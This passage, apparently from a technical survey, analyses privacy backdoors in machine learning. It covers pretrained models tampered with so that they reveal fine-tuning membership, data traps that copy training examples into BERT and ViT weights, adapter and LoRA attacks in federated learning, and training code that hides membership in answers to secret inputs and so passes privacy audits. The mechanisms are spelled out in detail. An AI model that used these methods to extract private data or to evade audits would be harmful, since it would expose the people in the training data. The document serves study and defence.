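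In the medical experiment, a victim who compared the downloaded model with the original ClinicalBERT would see at once that somebody had trained it further. Before fine-tuning, the original had a validation loss of 5.01 on the hospital notes, while the altered model had a loss of 1.42. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 150 equally likely words and choosing among four. The altered model was already slightly better than the original became after fine-tuning, when its loss was 1.48. The attacker's auxiliary records evidently resembled the victim's notes so closely that the alteration provided most of the benefit of fine-tuning in advance. A victim who made no comparison might see the low loss only as a good sign.

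This also makes the jump from 2.4% to 93.3% hard to interpret. The altered model had received extra training on both medical text and the targets, while the unaltered model had received neither. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same extra medical text but not on the targets. The sample was small too. With 75 targets, a 1% limit on false positives allows none in a run.

The text experiments also compare the altered model with a fairly weak attack on the unaltered one, which uses only the fine-tuned model's loss. An attacker who has the original pretrained model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) does this without tampering or shadow models. It examines the words that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning will usually have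 raised the probability of the correct word in those places. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles, the method had a detection rate of 82.6%. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also compares a fine-tuned model with its base, using a classifier that the attacker trains once on public models and can then apply to others.

An attacker may therefore get much of the benefit without altering anything, at least when the victim trains all the weights. This may not hold for LoRA. The detection rate on unaltered GPT-2 fell to 1.5% with LoRA on the same articles, while Wen and colleagues still found 32.6% of members using an altered model with LoRA. The comparison is loose because the models, data and scoring differ, but it suggests that altering a model helps most in settings where unaltered models leak the least.

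The basic effect has some independent support. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who also found that poisoned pretrained models increase leakage through membership inference. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper, *Rigging the foundation*, on manipulating pretraining for the same purpose.

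As a first precaution, Wen and colleagues suggest that developers publish checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. A victim could then reject a modified copy of a well-known model, but would have no protection against a dishonest original developer. *TriShield* (2026), a defence for language models that several parties fine-tune together, inspects the weights for nearly identical rows, a sign of a backdoor built to store data. Wen and colleagues change the weights through ordinary training, so there is no reason to expect such rows.

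### A unit that only one record activates

Feng and Tramèr take a more precise approach in a separate 2024 paper, also titled *Privacy Backdoors*. Most of the paper is about data traps, which store whole training examples in a model's weights, but it also describes a simpler backdoor that tests for a single record. The target record acts as the trigger. The attacker sets the weights so that one unit near the end of the network has a large output for that record and an output of zero for everything else.

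Suppose the target is a photograph of a ship and the unit's output is *h*. The attacker also arranges for every other unit in that layer to be zero on this photograph. The score for label *j* is then

*z*_*j* = *w*_*j* *h* + *b*_*j*,

where *w*_*j* is the weight from the unit to the label and *b*_*j* is a constant for that label. As in the one-weight model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is

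*h* (*p*_*j* − *y*_*j*),

where *p*_*j* is the probability the model gives to label *j*, and *y*_*j* is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.

For any other photograph, *h* and the gradient are both zero, so these weights stay where the attacker set them. If the victim's data contains the ship, the weights change. The attacker queries the model with the ship before publishing the model and again after the victim has fine-tuned it, and looks for a clear change in the scores. With *h* = 10, a step size of 0.01 and a model that gives "truck" a probability of 1 for the ship, a single training step on the ship raises the "ship" score by 1 and lowers the "truck" score by 1. The constants *b*_*j* also shift during training, but a large *h* makes the change in the weights much easier to detect.

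Feng and Tramèr say that this backdoor allows perfect membership inference. It depends on a weight that only one record can change, whereas Wen's attack depends on how much a network happens to learn or forget. But the attacker has to build a unit for each person of interest, and the unit must not activate on records that the attacker has never seen.

### Why this is the worst case for private training

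The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step works like this:

1. The algorithm picks each training record for the batch at random, with some small probability *q*.
2. It computes a gradient for each chosen record and shrinks any gradient *g* whose length exceeds a limit *C*, replacing it with *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*).
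3. It adds up the shrunken gradients and adds random noise to every weight's total, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*C*.
4. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

The limit keeps any one record from changing the model much, and the noise makes its remaining effect hard to detect. Epsilon depends on *q*, σ and the number of steps.

The proof calculates epsilon for the worst possible record, whose whole gradient falls on one weight that no other record affects. It also assumes that this happens in every step and that the attacker sees the noisy result of each one. A real attacker usually sees only the final model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) calls the stronger assumption "not entirely realistic". In experiments on CIFAR-10, *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) found that attacks become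 much weaker without access to the intermediate steps. Results like these encourage developers to accept a large epsilon because they believe the true leakage is far below the bound.

The one-unit backdoor is designed to create the worst case. Because *h* is large, almost all of the ship's gradient falls on the weights attached to the unit. When the model gives "truck" a probability of 1 for the ship, the gradient is −*h* for the "ship" weight and +*h* for the "truck" weight. Scaling the gradient down to length *C* = 1 leaves −0.71 and +0.71. Every other record contributes zero to both weights.

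The attacker doesn't need to see the individual steps, because the ship changes the same two weights in the same direction every time, and those changes add up and remain after fine-tuning. In an ordinary network, other records change the same weights, and the direction of a record's gradient shifts as the model learns.

### The leakage compared with the bound

Feng and Tramèr tested this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and a 1% chance of picking each image at each step. Their longest run made 156 passes through the data, or 15,600 steps, for an epsilon of 8. A member is picked about 156 times, so its pushes add up to about 156. The noise over 15,600 steps has a standard deviation of √15,600, or about 125. The attacker therefore has to distinguish a normal curve centred on 156 from one centred on 0, each with a standard deviation of about 125.

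Those curves overlap heavily, so the attack is no longer perfect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the calculated true-positive rate is about 14%, compared with 1% for guessing.

To compare the attack with the guarantee, Feng and Tramèr turned it into an epsilon of its own:

estimated ε = max over *t* of log[(*P*_in(*t*) − δ) / *P*_out(*t*)].

Here *P*_in(*t*) is the chance that a member's total is at least *t*, *P*_out(*t*) is the same chance for a non-member, and δ is the small extra allowance in the guarantee, set to 0.00001. If the estimate equaled the guaranteed epsilon, the guarantee could not be tightened.

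| Layers that the victim trains | Guaranteed ε | Estimated ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 1 | 0.6 | 36.4% |
| Final layer | 3 | 2.2 | 42.0% |
| Final layer | 5 | 3.6 | 42.7% |
| Final layer | 8 | 5.8 | 42.1% |
| Last three layers | 3 | 2.2 | 52.2% |

The estimates are between 64% and 73% of the guarantee. They assume that all of the target's gradient falls on the chosen weights. In the experiments, at least 97% of it did, which lowers the estimates only slightly.

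Feng and Tramèr conclude that a loose guarantee is unsafe when the victim can't trust the model's supplier, and they mention a production system with an epsilon above 8. This conclusion is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. At an epsilon of 8, the ratio in the formula peaks at a threshold so strict that the attack flags roughly one non-member in ten million and four members in 100,000. An estimate of 5.8 therefore means that a few rare results would be very strong evidence of membership, while most members would remain hidden. Feng and Tramèr also point out that proving a tighter bound for attackers who see only the final model requires assumptions that exclude backdoors like this one, which follows directly from the construction.

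The setting also favoured the attacker. The victim trained only the last one to three layers and froze the rest of the network (the *backbone*), so the unit's response to the target could not change. The attack is most stable if the attacker also chooses the starting weights of the final layer. If the victim sets those weights at random, the noise might change the model's label for the target, which would move the gradient to different weights. Feng and Tramèr treat this as unlikely and leave it out of their estimates. They computed the leakage from the formula instead of training many models and attacking each one. The model was a small network that got fewer than half of the test images right when the victim trained only the final layer, although they describe it as performing well.

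### Evidence from fully trained networks

Annamalai and De Cristofaro provide a useful check because they trained every layer and measured the leakage by attacking the models. For each estimate, they trained 200 networks from the same starting weights, half with a target record and half without, and tried to tell the two groups apart using each network's loss on that record. The target was a blank image, which earlier work had found especially easy to detect.

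The researchers compared random starting weights with weights they had pretrained on similar data. At a guaranteed epsilon of 10, pretrained weights raised the estimated epsilon from 3.41 to 6.48 on MNIST and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10. A pretrained network already handles ordinary images well, so those images produce small gradients and the blank image's gradient stands out. On MNIST, the average gradient length in the first step fell from 1.00 to 0.51 as pretraining increased.

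These starting weights contained no hidden unit and came from ordinary pretraining on data very similar to the victim's, so an unaltered model could leave an unusual record almost as exposed as a backdoored one would. The one-unit backdoor also lets the attacker choose which record to expose, and that record can be an ordinary photograph. The choice of starting weights mattered much less when Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only the last layer, as in most of Feng and Tramèr's tests. In that setup, the estimate was above 7.5 out of 10 even with ordinary starting weights, for a target record designed to be easy to detect.

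Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the whole dataset in every step, whereas DP-SGD normally picks a random batch. They leave open whether attacks on fully trained networks can come as close to the bound with random batches.

None of these attacks breaks differential privacy. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, including malicious ones, so it also limits the attack by Wen and colleagues. At an epsilon of 8, though, that limit is too loose to help much, so a victim who relies on it still depends on the model's supplier being honest.

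## Pretrained models altered to store fine-tuning examples in their weights

The one-unit backdoor reveals only whether the victim used a record the attacker already has, but the main attack in Feng and Tramèr's *Privacy Backdoors* recovers records the attacker has never seen. The attacker builds *data traps* into a pretrained model. Each trap is a unit that copies one fine-tuning example into its own weights and then switches off, so that later training doesn't overwrite the copy. If the victim publishes the fine-tuned model, the attacker can read the examples from its weights.

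### How two gradients reveal an input

A trap is an ordinary ReLU unit,

*h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of numbers the unit receives, *w* holds one weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant called the bias. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*. When the unit is active, the chain rule gives

gradient for *w* = *g* *x* and gradient for *b* = *g*.

Dividing the first gradient by the second returns *x*, whatever the value of *g*.

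For example, a unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 0.1 for the input (0.8, 0.3). If *g* is 5, the gradients are (4, 1.5) for the weights and 5 for the bias. With a step size of 0.1, training lowers the weights by 0.4 and 0.15 and the bias by 0.5. An attacker who knows the starting values can divide 0.4 and 0.15 by 0.5 to recover the input, 0.8 and 0.3, without knowing the step size, the label or the loss.

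The division fails if two inputs in the same batch activate the unit, because their gradients add up. If the other input is (0.5, 0.9) and *g* is the same for both, the attacker gets (0.65, 0.6), the average of the two inputs.

This method comes from research on federated learning, in which a central server sends users a shared model and collects their updates. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) credits Phong and colleagues as among the first to discuss the division. Their version worked for a single input, and *Robbing the Fed* extends it to large batches. In this attack, the server adds a layer in which every unit measures the same property, such as an image's brightness, but has a different threshold. Suppose a batch contains three images, with brightnesses of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. A unit with a threshold of 0.5 responds to all three, and one with a threshold of 0.6 responds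 only to the brightest two. If the later layers treat both units alike, subtracting one unit's gradients from the other's leaves only the darkest image's contribution, and the division then recovers that image.

With 128 such units, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. In another test, they recovered one photograph from an update averaged over 16,384 photographs.

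### Making the unit switch off

An attacker who publishes a pretrained model sees only the final result of fine-tuning, whereas the server in federated learning sees each update soon after users compute it. In Feng and Tramèr's first experiment, the victim's training took about 3,100 steps. A trap that stayed active throughout would store a blend of many examples in its weights.

The first capture therefore has to switch the trap off for good. If the trap captures an input *x̂* with step size η, the sum inside the unit changes for every later input *x* by

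−η *g* (*x̂* · *x* + 1).

The trap stays off if this change is negative and large enough for every *x*. This requires the term in brackets to be positive and the gradient *g* to be positive and large. The attacker can ensure that the term in brackets is positive by having the network scale its inputs to lie between 0 and 1.

In the two-number example, the weights after the capture are 0.6 and 0.85 and the bias is −1.5. Even the largest possible input, (1, 1), now gives a sum of −0.05, so no input can activate the unit again. If *g* had been 2, the same input would give 0.58, so some inputs could still activate the unit. If *g* had been −5, the weights and bias would have risen, and the unit would respond to more inputs than before.

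To make *g* large, the attacker multiplies the trap's output by a large weight *a* and passes it on to the label scores. The victim normally adds a new final layer with random starting weights, so the trap has a random weight *v*_*j* to each label *j*. The gradient that reaches the trap is

*g* = *a* Σ_*j* (*p*_*j* − *y*_*j*) *v*_*j*,

where, as before, *p*_*j* is the model's probability for label *j* and *y*_*j* is 1 only for the correct label. If *a* is large enough, the trap's signal swamps the ordinary scores, and the label with the largest *v*_*j* gets almost all the probability. The sum then reduces to

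*g* ≈ *a* (*v*_largest − *v*_correct),

which is positive whenever the model chooses a wrong label.

Suppose *a* is 1,000 and the weights to three labels are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The trap's output of 0.1 becomes 100, which adds 30, 10 and −10 to the scores, so the model predicts the first label. If the third label is correct, *g* is 1,000 × 0.4 = 400, far more than enough to switch off the trap. If the first label is correct, *g* is close to zero or slightly negative, and the trap stays open.

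Since the victim's weights are random, each of the *C* labels is equally likely to have the largest one. The model therefore chooses the correct label with probability of about 1/*C*, and the trap switches off with probability of about 1 − 1/*C*. That is 90% with ten classes and 99.9% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With 64 traps and ten classes, the attacker should expect at most about 58 successful captures. (The paper once gives the probability of failure as 1 − 1/*C*, but its own formula for the number of captures implies 1/*C*.)

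An attacker who publishes a complete classifier, including the final layer, can avoid most of these failures by connecting each trap to a label that the captured example is unlikely to have. When Feng and Tramèr did this with small image networks, every trap switched off, even with only ten classes.

### Choosing the threshold

The bias determines how many of the victim's examples can activate a trap. If none can, the trap stays empty. If too many can, two of them are likely to arrive in the same batch. For a dataset of *D* examples and batches of *B*, Feng and Tramèr want the fraction *p* that can activate a trap to satisfy

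*p* > 1/*D* and *p* ≪ 1/*B*.

Their first victim trained a small network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 64, so *p* had to be above 0.0001 and well below 0.016. They chose 0.001, so about ten images activate each trap. The chance that the first batch to activate a trap contains two or more of those ten is about 3%. If 100 images could activate each trap, the chance would be nearly 30%.

This range is wide, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of the victim's data and could set the biases using a similar public dataset. The experiments didn't fully test this, because Feng and Tramèr calculated the thresholds from the victim's own data and loosened them to imitate an attacker who knows less.

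Each trap also needs its own weights, so that different traps catch different examples. Random weights work, but the attacker can't control what they capture. The attacker can target a kind of image by using a similar picture as the weights. In one test, the captured photographs closely resembled these "bait" images, often with nearly the same background.

The small network had 256 units in each hidden layer, 64 of which served as traps. After 20 passes through the data, most of the recovered images were practically indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps had failed to switch off and held an unreadable blend of many images. Others held a mixture of two images from the same batch, which an attacker might still be able to interpret. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, fewer traps failed to switch off, consistent with the 1/*C* rule.

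### Traps in transformers

Most large models today are *transformers*, which split an input into tokens and represent each token as a list of numbers called features. An image token is a square patch of the image. Feng and Tramèr built traps into two transformers, ViT-B/32 for images and BERT-base for text. Both have 12 blocks of layers and 768 features for each token.

The attacker divides the features into three groups so that the traps don't disturb the model's normal computation. In the image model, 448 features are used for that computation, 256 hold the data to be captured and the information that selects it, and 64 carry the traps' signals to the final layer.

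A trap like the one in the small network would capture single tokens, so the attacker might end up with one word from each of many different sentences. To capture a whole sentence, the attacker gives each token two keys. One identifies its position, and the other is an average over all the tokens, so every token in the sentence has the same one. A trap then computes

*h* = max(0, position match + sentence match − threshold).

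Suppose the position match is 10 in the right place and at most 1 anywhere else, and the sentence match varies between 0 and 3. A threshold of 12.5 then admits only tokens in the right position of a strongly matching sentence. With one trap for each position, a group of 48 traps can capture a sentence of up to 48 tokens. The whole group sends its signal through a single feature, so its traps switch off together.

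The signal must still be strong at the final layer, or the returning gradient will be too weak to switch the traps off. An early layer therefore amplifies the signal, and the remaining blocks pass it along while they process the ordinary features. The attacker also sets a layer to erase the keys after the traps have used them, because the keys' large values would distort the ordinary features.

*Layer normalisation* makes this difficult. It subtracts the average of a token's features, μ, and divides by their standard deviation, σ:

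normalised *x* = (*x* − μ)/σ.

Layer normalization divides features by their standard deviation, σ. A strong trap signal increases σ, which shrinks the gradient needed to switch the trap off and changes every ordinary feature. To prevent this, the attacker adds a large constant to some of the features before normalization. If half of them gain 1,000, σ is about 500 for every input. The attacker then multiplies the normalized features by 500 to restore the original scale, so the layer barely changes the relationships within each half.

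These transformers also use GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU that never switches off completely, so a closed trap still picks up small traces of other examples. The attacker reduces this by making the traps' inputs large, because GELU and ReLU behave almost identically on large inputs, and by suppressing weak signals in the next layer.

### What the transformer traps captured

The victim fine-tuned the image model on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. The recovered photographs are recognisable but grey and coarse. To save space, each trap stores a 32 by 32 pixel patch as 8 by 8 grey values, which reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to 56 by 56.

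| Image model | Test accuracy on Caltech 101 |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% |
| Reduced to make room for the traps | 91.3% |
| Reduced, with traps | 82.6% |

A drop of more than 12 percentage points could easily alert a victim who also tried the original model. Much of the drop came from the traps, whose large gradients disturb the rest of the network. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting with a larger model, but they didn't test this.

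The victim fine-tuned the altered BERT model to sort questions from the TREC dataset into 50 types, and it reached 78% test accuracy. The full list of sentences recovered from one run has 16 entries. Ten each correspond to a single training question, such as "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Some of these ten end with a few stray words, because a short question leaves some of the traps in a group empty and they later pick up words from other questions. Three more entries are readable, although other questions had also activated their traps. Many questions had activated the traps behind another two, and the last entry is a jumble of four questions.

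Feng and Tramèr report only runs in which the model remained useful. In a transformer, a trap that fails to switch off can send large gradients through the network in later batches and ruin the model. They argue that a victim whose fine-tuning failed would try again with different settings. This is plausible, but they don't say how often fine-tuning failed.

To limit this risk, Feng and Tramèr used fewer groups of traps than classes. The 1/*C* rule suggests that this isn't enough by itself. With 50 classes, 16 independent groups would all switch off in about 72% of runs, while 49 groups would do so in only 37%. The claim of "guaranteed success" in their abstract is too strong for the transformer attack.

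The victim's training settings may also have helped the attacker. The step size for the image model's final layer was 2,000 times smaller than for the rest of the network, so the random weights that switch the traps off hardly changed. Many practitioners instead train a new final layer faster than the rest. The researchers also turned off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables units during training, and replaced one of BERT's activation functions with ReLU. They say these choices are reasonable and don't affect ordinary performance, but it is unclear how well the attack would work with other settings.

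A simpler attack on the image model captures single patches instead of whole photographs. It needs no keys, so it is probably less fragile, and it can collect parts of many more images. Most patches reveal little, but in tests on pet photographs, some showed a dog's face.

### Recovering captured inputs through queries

In the attacks described so far, the attacker can read the fine-tuned weights. Feng and Tramèr also show that an attacker with only black-box access can recover an image from a small network.

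The attacker looks for the *critical point* at which a closed trap opens again. The trap stays closed for every normal input, but the attacker may be able to send abnormal ones, such as images with negative brightness. As an input changes, the network's output stays almost constant until the trap opens, then changes steeply because the attacker gave the trap a large outgoing weight.

Suppose the trap from the two-number example captured (0.8, 0.3) with *g* = 400 and a step size of 0.1. Its weights are now −31 and −11, and its bias is −41. The attacker sends inputs of the form (*c*, 0), which activate the trap when −31*c* − 41 is above zero. The bend is where this expression equals zero, at *c* = −1.32, so the attacker estimates the first number as −1/*c* = 0.76, close to the true value of 0.8. Inputs of the form (0, *c*) give an estimate of 0.27 for the second number, whose true value is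 0.3. The small errors come from the trap's original weights and bias, and they shrink as the update that captured the input gets larger.

Finding a bend takes only a few queries, because two points on the steep part of the output determine a straight line. Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, with fewer than 10,000 queries.

The attack needs few queries, but its other requirements are demanding. The attacker needs numerical outputs and must be able to submit any numbers as input, including negative brightness values, which a service that accepts only ordinary image files would not allow. The method also relies on the trap reading the pixels directly, and Feng and Tramèr didn't demonstrate the method on transformers. An attacker who controls the training code can more simply make the model encode training data in its labels.

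### LoRA, Adam and larger models

Feng and Tramèr's attack assumes that the victim trains all the model's weights for a classification task, using plain *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Many people fine-tune language models with LoRA or the Adam optimiser instead. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work.

LoRA stops the original trap from working because it freezes the weights that would store the example. Moving the trap into LoRA's added matrices doesn't solve the attacker's problem. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that these matrices usually have no activation function after them, so the attacker can't make them respond to only some inputs.

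Sami and colleagues' own attack works on LoRA in federated learning. The server alters the pretrained model so that each column of one LoRA matrix receives a gradient containing a weighted average of the user's tokens, with one token weighted far more heavily than the others. The server can then recover that token from the column's gradient. LoRA matrices typically have only 1 to 64 of these columns, so the attack combines matrices from several blocks to recover more tokens. The server has to see the user's gradients, and it can reset the LoRA matrices in every round. Sami and colleagues acknowledge that the altered model may train badly, but argue that users often don't watch the training loss. The attack doesn't show that someone who only published a model could recover data from a victim who used LoRA privately.

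Adam causes a different problem because it scales each weight's step using that weight's past gradients. If a weight receives only one gradient, Adam keeps the direction of the change but loses almost all information about the gradient's size. In the two-number example, both weights and the bias would move by the same amount, so the division would give (1, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.3). An image trap would return every pixel that isn't completely black at the same brightness.

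Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Efficiency to Leakage* that an attacker can still recover text after training with AdamW, a common version of Adam. They also study federated learning. In their setup, the server supplies an *adapter*, a small added network that users train while the main model stays frozen. The adapter represents each token with 64 numbers that can be positive or negative, so the signs alone reveal a lot about the word. Each of the adapter's units responds only to inputs within a narrow range, and the attacker hopes that exactly one example falls into each range.

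In the main tests, the victim had 800 examples and the adapter had 2,000 of these units. The attack recovered between 53% and 77% of the examples on two datasets, one of news articles and one of questions about Wikipedia passages. Much of the loss occurs because some examples fall into the same range by chance. If all 800 fell into the ranges at random, about 67% would be alone in their range. The largest model in these tests was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

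The recovered text was almost perfect with SGD, with an average similarity in meaning to the original of at least 0.98, where 1 is identical. With AdamW, the average ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. One recovered passage had "several hiatus" where the original said "a hiatus", but a reader could still follow it. Shi and colleagues also report that the attack works when the rest of the model uses LoRA, including on models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. The memorising layer can't use LoRA, because the low-rank update loses too much of the stored data.

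To hide the adapter, the attacker makes it add the same number to all of a token's features. Layer normalisation subtracts the average, so it should cancel this addition completely. But if the addition didn't affect the loss, the memorising units would receive no gradient and couldn't store anything. The attack must therefore rely on the cancellation becoming imperfect during training.

This setting is easier for the attacker than the one Feng and Tramèr chose. The victim trains for only 16 steps and sees each example once, so a stored example doesn't have to remain intact through thousands of updates. The server also installs an unusual activation function, whereas Feng and Tramèr avoided changes to the architecture because such changes might make the attack too obvious.

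*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) also considers victims who download a language model and fine-tune it privately. The attack targets secrets such as phone numbers and passwords for online services, but its backdoor is hidden in the program code that comes with many models. The paper therefore doesn't show whether altering a large language model's weights alone could capture such secrets.

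## Training code that hides membership in the model's answers to secret inputs

A data trap has to capture private examples through the ordinary gradients of someone else's training run. An attacker who writes the training code has an easier job, because the code can read all the private data. Even if the victim runs the code on a sealed machine, the finished model leaves that machine and can carry data out. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) demonstrated several ways to do this.

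If the victim publishes the weights, the training code can write data into them. A weight is usually a 32-bit number whose lowest bits hardly affect the model's predictions. Song and colleagues overwrote the lowest 18 bits of all 460,000 weights in a CIFAR-10 model, which made room for 8.3 million bits of compressed training data and lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points. The same method stored 70% of a text classifier's training documents in its weights. The victim can destroy the hidden data by filling the low bits with random noise before publishing the model.

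### Pictures encoded as labels

That precaution doesn't help against a method that needs only black-box access. The attacker's code adds synthetic inputs to the training data, such as black images with one lit pixel, and chooses their labels to encode private data. The model memorises these inputs while also learning its real task. Later, the attacker regenerates the inputs, sends them to the model and decodes the labels it returns. Each synthetic input works like a trigger, except that the output depends on the victim's data.

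A label chosen from *c* classes can carry at most log₂ *c* bits, rounded down, so a label chosen from eight carries 3 bits and a yes-or-no answer carries 1. A full-colour CIFAR-10 picture takes 24,576 bits. Song and colleagues reduced each picture to 16 shades of grey, or 4 bits for each of its 1,024 pixels, and used two synthetic inputs per pixel. One rough picture therefore takes about 2,000 inputs (Chen and Pattabiraman put it at 1,960).

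On CIFAR-10, adding 49,000 synthetic inputs stored 25 training images and lowered accuracy by 0.69 points, while adding 98,000 stored 50 and lowered it by 1.41 points. At that rate, storing all 50,000 training images would take about 100 million synthetic inputs. Even one recovered medical image would be a serious breach, but most people in the data would be safe from this attack. Song and colleagues expected that revealing only membership would take much less information per record, though they didn't test it.

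### One secret input for each record

Chen and Pattabiraman built that attack. For every training record *x*, their code generates a *secret input* *x\**, an image of random noise that depends on the exact contents of *x*, so different records get different noise. The training objective becomes

total loss = Σ [−log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y\** | *x\**)],

where *y* is the record's correct label and *y\** is a label for the noise that the attacker can work out again later. Nothing in the noise indicates a class, so the model can lower the second term only by memorising each secret input.

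To check whether someone's record was in the training data, the attacker generates the secret input for that record and sends it to the model in place of the record. If the model is very confident in *y\**, the record was a member. If the record was not in the data, the model was not trained on that noise and has not learned to link it to *y\**.

With 25,000 secret inputs, this method covers 25,000 records, whereas Song's method would store about a dozen pictures. But the attacker learns only whether each record was in the training data, and must already have an exact copy of the record.

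The first version worked only moderately well, identifying an average of 52.07% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% across all the settings Chen and Pattabiraman tried. The test error rose by 16.45% of its original value, for example from 12% to about 14%.

The models had memorised the labels of the secret inputs, but that isn't enough for membership inference. With ten classes, a model has roughly a one in ten chance of giving the expected label to noise it has never seen. An attacker who checked only the label would mistake about 10% of non-members for members, a hundred times the limit. The model has to be far more confident in the expected labels for members' secret inputs than it ever is by chance for non-members'. Song's attack didn't need this higher confidence, because it used only the labels.

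Chen and Pattabiraman traced the weak memorisation to *batch normalisation*, which works like layer normalisation but computes each feature's average and standard deviation over the current batch. Real photographs and noise have very different averages, so statistics computed over both don't normalise either one well.

Suppose a feature averages 4 on photographs with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 on the secret inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the overall average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.1. After normalisation, the standard deviation is 0.47 instead of 1 for the photographs, and only 0.05 for the secret inputs. The next layer therefore receives almost identical values for all the secret inputs, although the model needs to tell these inputs apart from one another.

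The remedy was to add a second set of normalisation layers used only for the secret inputs. The attacker can't directly select which set the model uses once the victim has deployed it, so the network has to select one based on the input. The attacker therefore gives all secret inputs roughly the same average and spread of pixel values, far from those of real photographs, and the altered network switches to the second set when it detects these values. This check is a backdoor, with the pixel statistics as its trigger.

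With this change, the average true-positive rate across all settings rose from 52% to 99.8%. In the main tests, on five image datasets with 12,500 training records each, the rate was 99.99%. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points on average and by 2.92 points at worst. When mislabelling data as in *Truth Serum* was aimed at every record at once, it found 31.8% of members and lowered accuracy by 46.5 points. The attacker doesn't need shadow models, since a single threshold found every member on CIFAR-10.

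The attack relies on the network having spare capacity and normalisation layers. It found 99% of members with a network of 1.5 million weights but only 45% with one of 0.57 million, which was also much less accurate when trained without the malicious code. With a network that had no normalisation layers, it found 48% of members, while an ordinary membership inference attack found 10% on the model trained without the malicious code.

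Adding secret inputs to each training step lengthened training from 85 minutes to 165, which an owner who had trained the same network before might notice. When the code instead replaced 30% of the records in each step with secret inputs, training took 108 minutes and the attack worked almost as well.

### Why the models pass a privacy audit

A cautious owner might run a membership attack on the finished model before releasing it. Chen and Pattabiraman ran this test with the likelihood-ratio attack and 128 shadow models, querying each model with the records themselves. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

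| Dataset | Honest code | Tampered code |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.06% | 12.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.30% | 41.51% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.85% | 6.75% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 0.76% | 0.62% |
| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 2.09% | 3.18% |

An owner who compared these columns would conclude that the outside code was harmless, even though its author could identify almost every member. The audit misses the leak because the tampering barely changes the model's answers on the records, and the extra information appears only in the answers to the secret inputs. An auditor who doesn't know how to generate those inputs has no realistic chance of finding them by trial. The same audit would detect Truth Serum, which makes the answers on the records themselves more revealing.

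A tampered model can even look safer than an untampered one in the standard audit. Chen and Pattabiraman combined their attack with SELENA, a defence that trains the final model on softened labels from models that were not trained on the record being labelled. The share of CIFAR-10 members identified in that audit fell from 12.46% to 1.72%, but an attacker using the secret inputs still found 99.73%. A malicious supplier could therefore cite a genuine test result when advertising the code as privacy-preserving.

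A passed audit therefore shows only that someone who queries the model with the records learns little. If the auditor doesn't trust the training code, the model could still leak anything up to the membership of every record. To rule that out, the auditor must inspect the code or retrain the model with trusted code. Chen and Pattabiraman suggest that the code might become part of the membership game, though they acknowledge that it is hard to inspect.

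Poisoned training data, like tampered code, can make a membership test unreliable. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of language models so that tests gave wrong answers about chosen texts. Existing tests then performed well below random guessing, even when they counted texts with a similar meaning as members. The paper also proves that a test's accuracy trades off against its robustness to such poisoning.

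### Defences and their cost

Chen and Pattabiraman tried several existing privacy defences on CIFAR-10. The attacker used the secret inputs in every case.

| Defence | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, gradient limit only, no noise | 4.74% | 14 points of accuracy |
| SELENA | 99.73% | 3.35 points |
| Penalty that makes outputs on members and non-members alike | over 99% | under 1 point on average |
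| Randomised output probabilities, same ranking of labels | 90.98% | none, as the predicted label stays the same |
| Dropout, 10% of units disabled | 99.99% | 1 point |
| Dropout, 50% of units disabled | 72.26% | error rate up by more than half |
| Stopping after 50 of 200 passes through the data | 36% | about 8 points |

SELENA and the output penalty failed because they restrain only the loss on the real records. The attacker's code computes that loss as the defence requires and adds its own term for the secret inputs. DP-SGD limits the gradient from both terms together, so the attacker can't avoid it this way. The version in the table adds no noise, so it gives no formal privacy guarantee. Adding noise improved protection but lowered accuracy further.

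A much less demanding countermeasure is for the owner to alter every record slightly, perhaps by changing a few pixels imperceptibly, before the supplied code reads the data. The secret input depends on the exact record, so the attacker's unaltered copy of a record then produces different noise and the query reveals nothing. Chen and Pattabiraman propose this defence but report no test of it, and an attacker might respond by generating secret inputs in a way that tolerates small changes.

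They also acknowledge that they know of no such attack outside the laboratory. The attack would work only if a real service accepted images of noise, and the service could try to reject or log them.

### Code that comes with a language model

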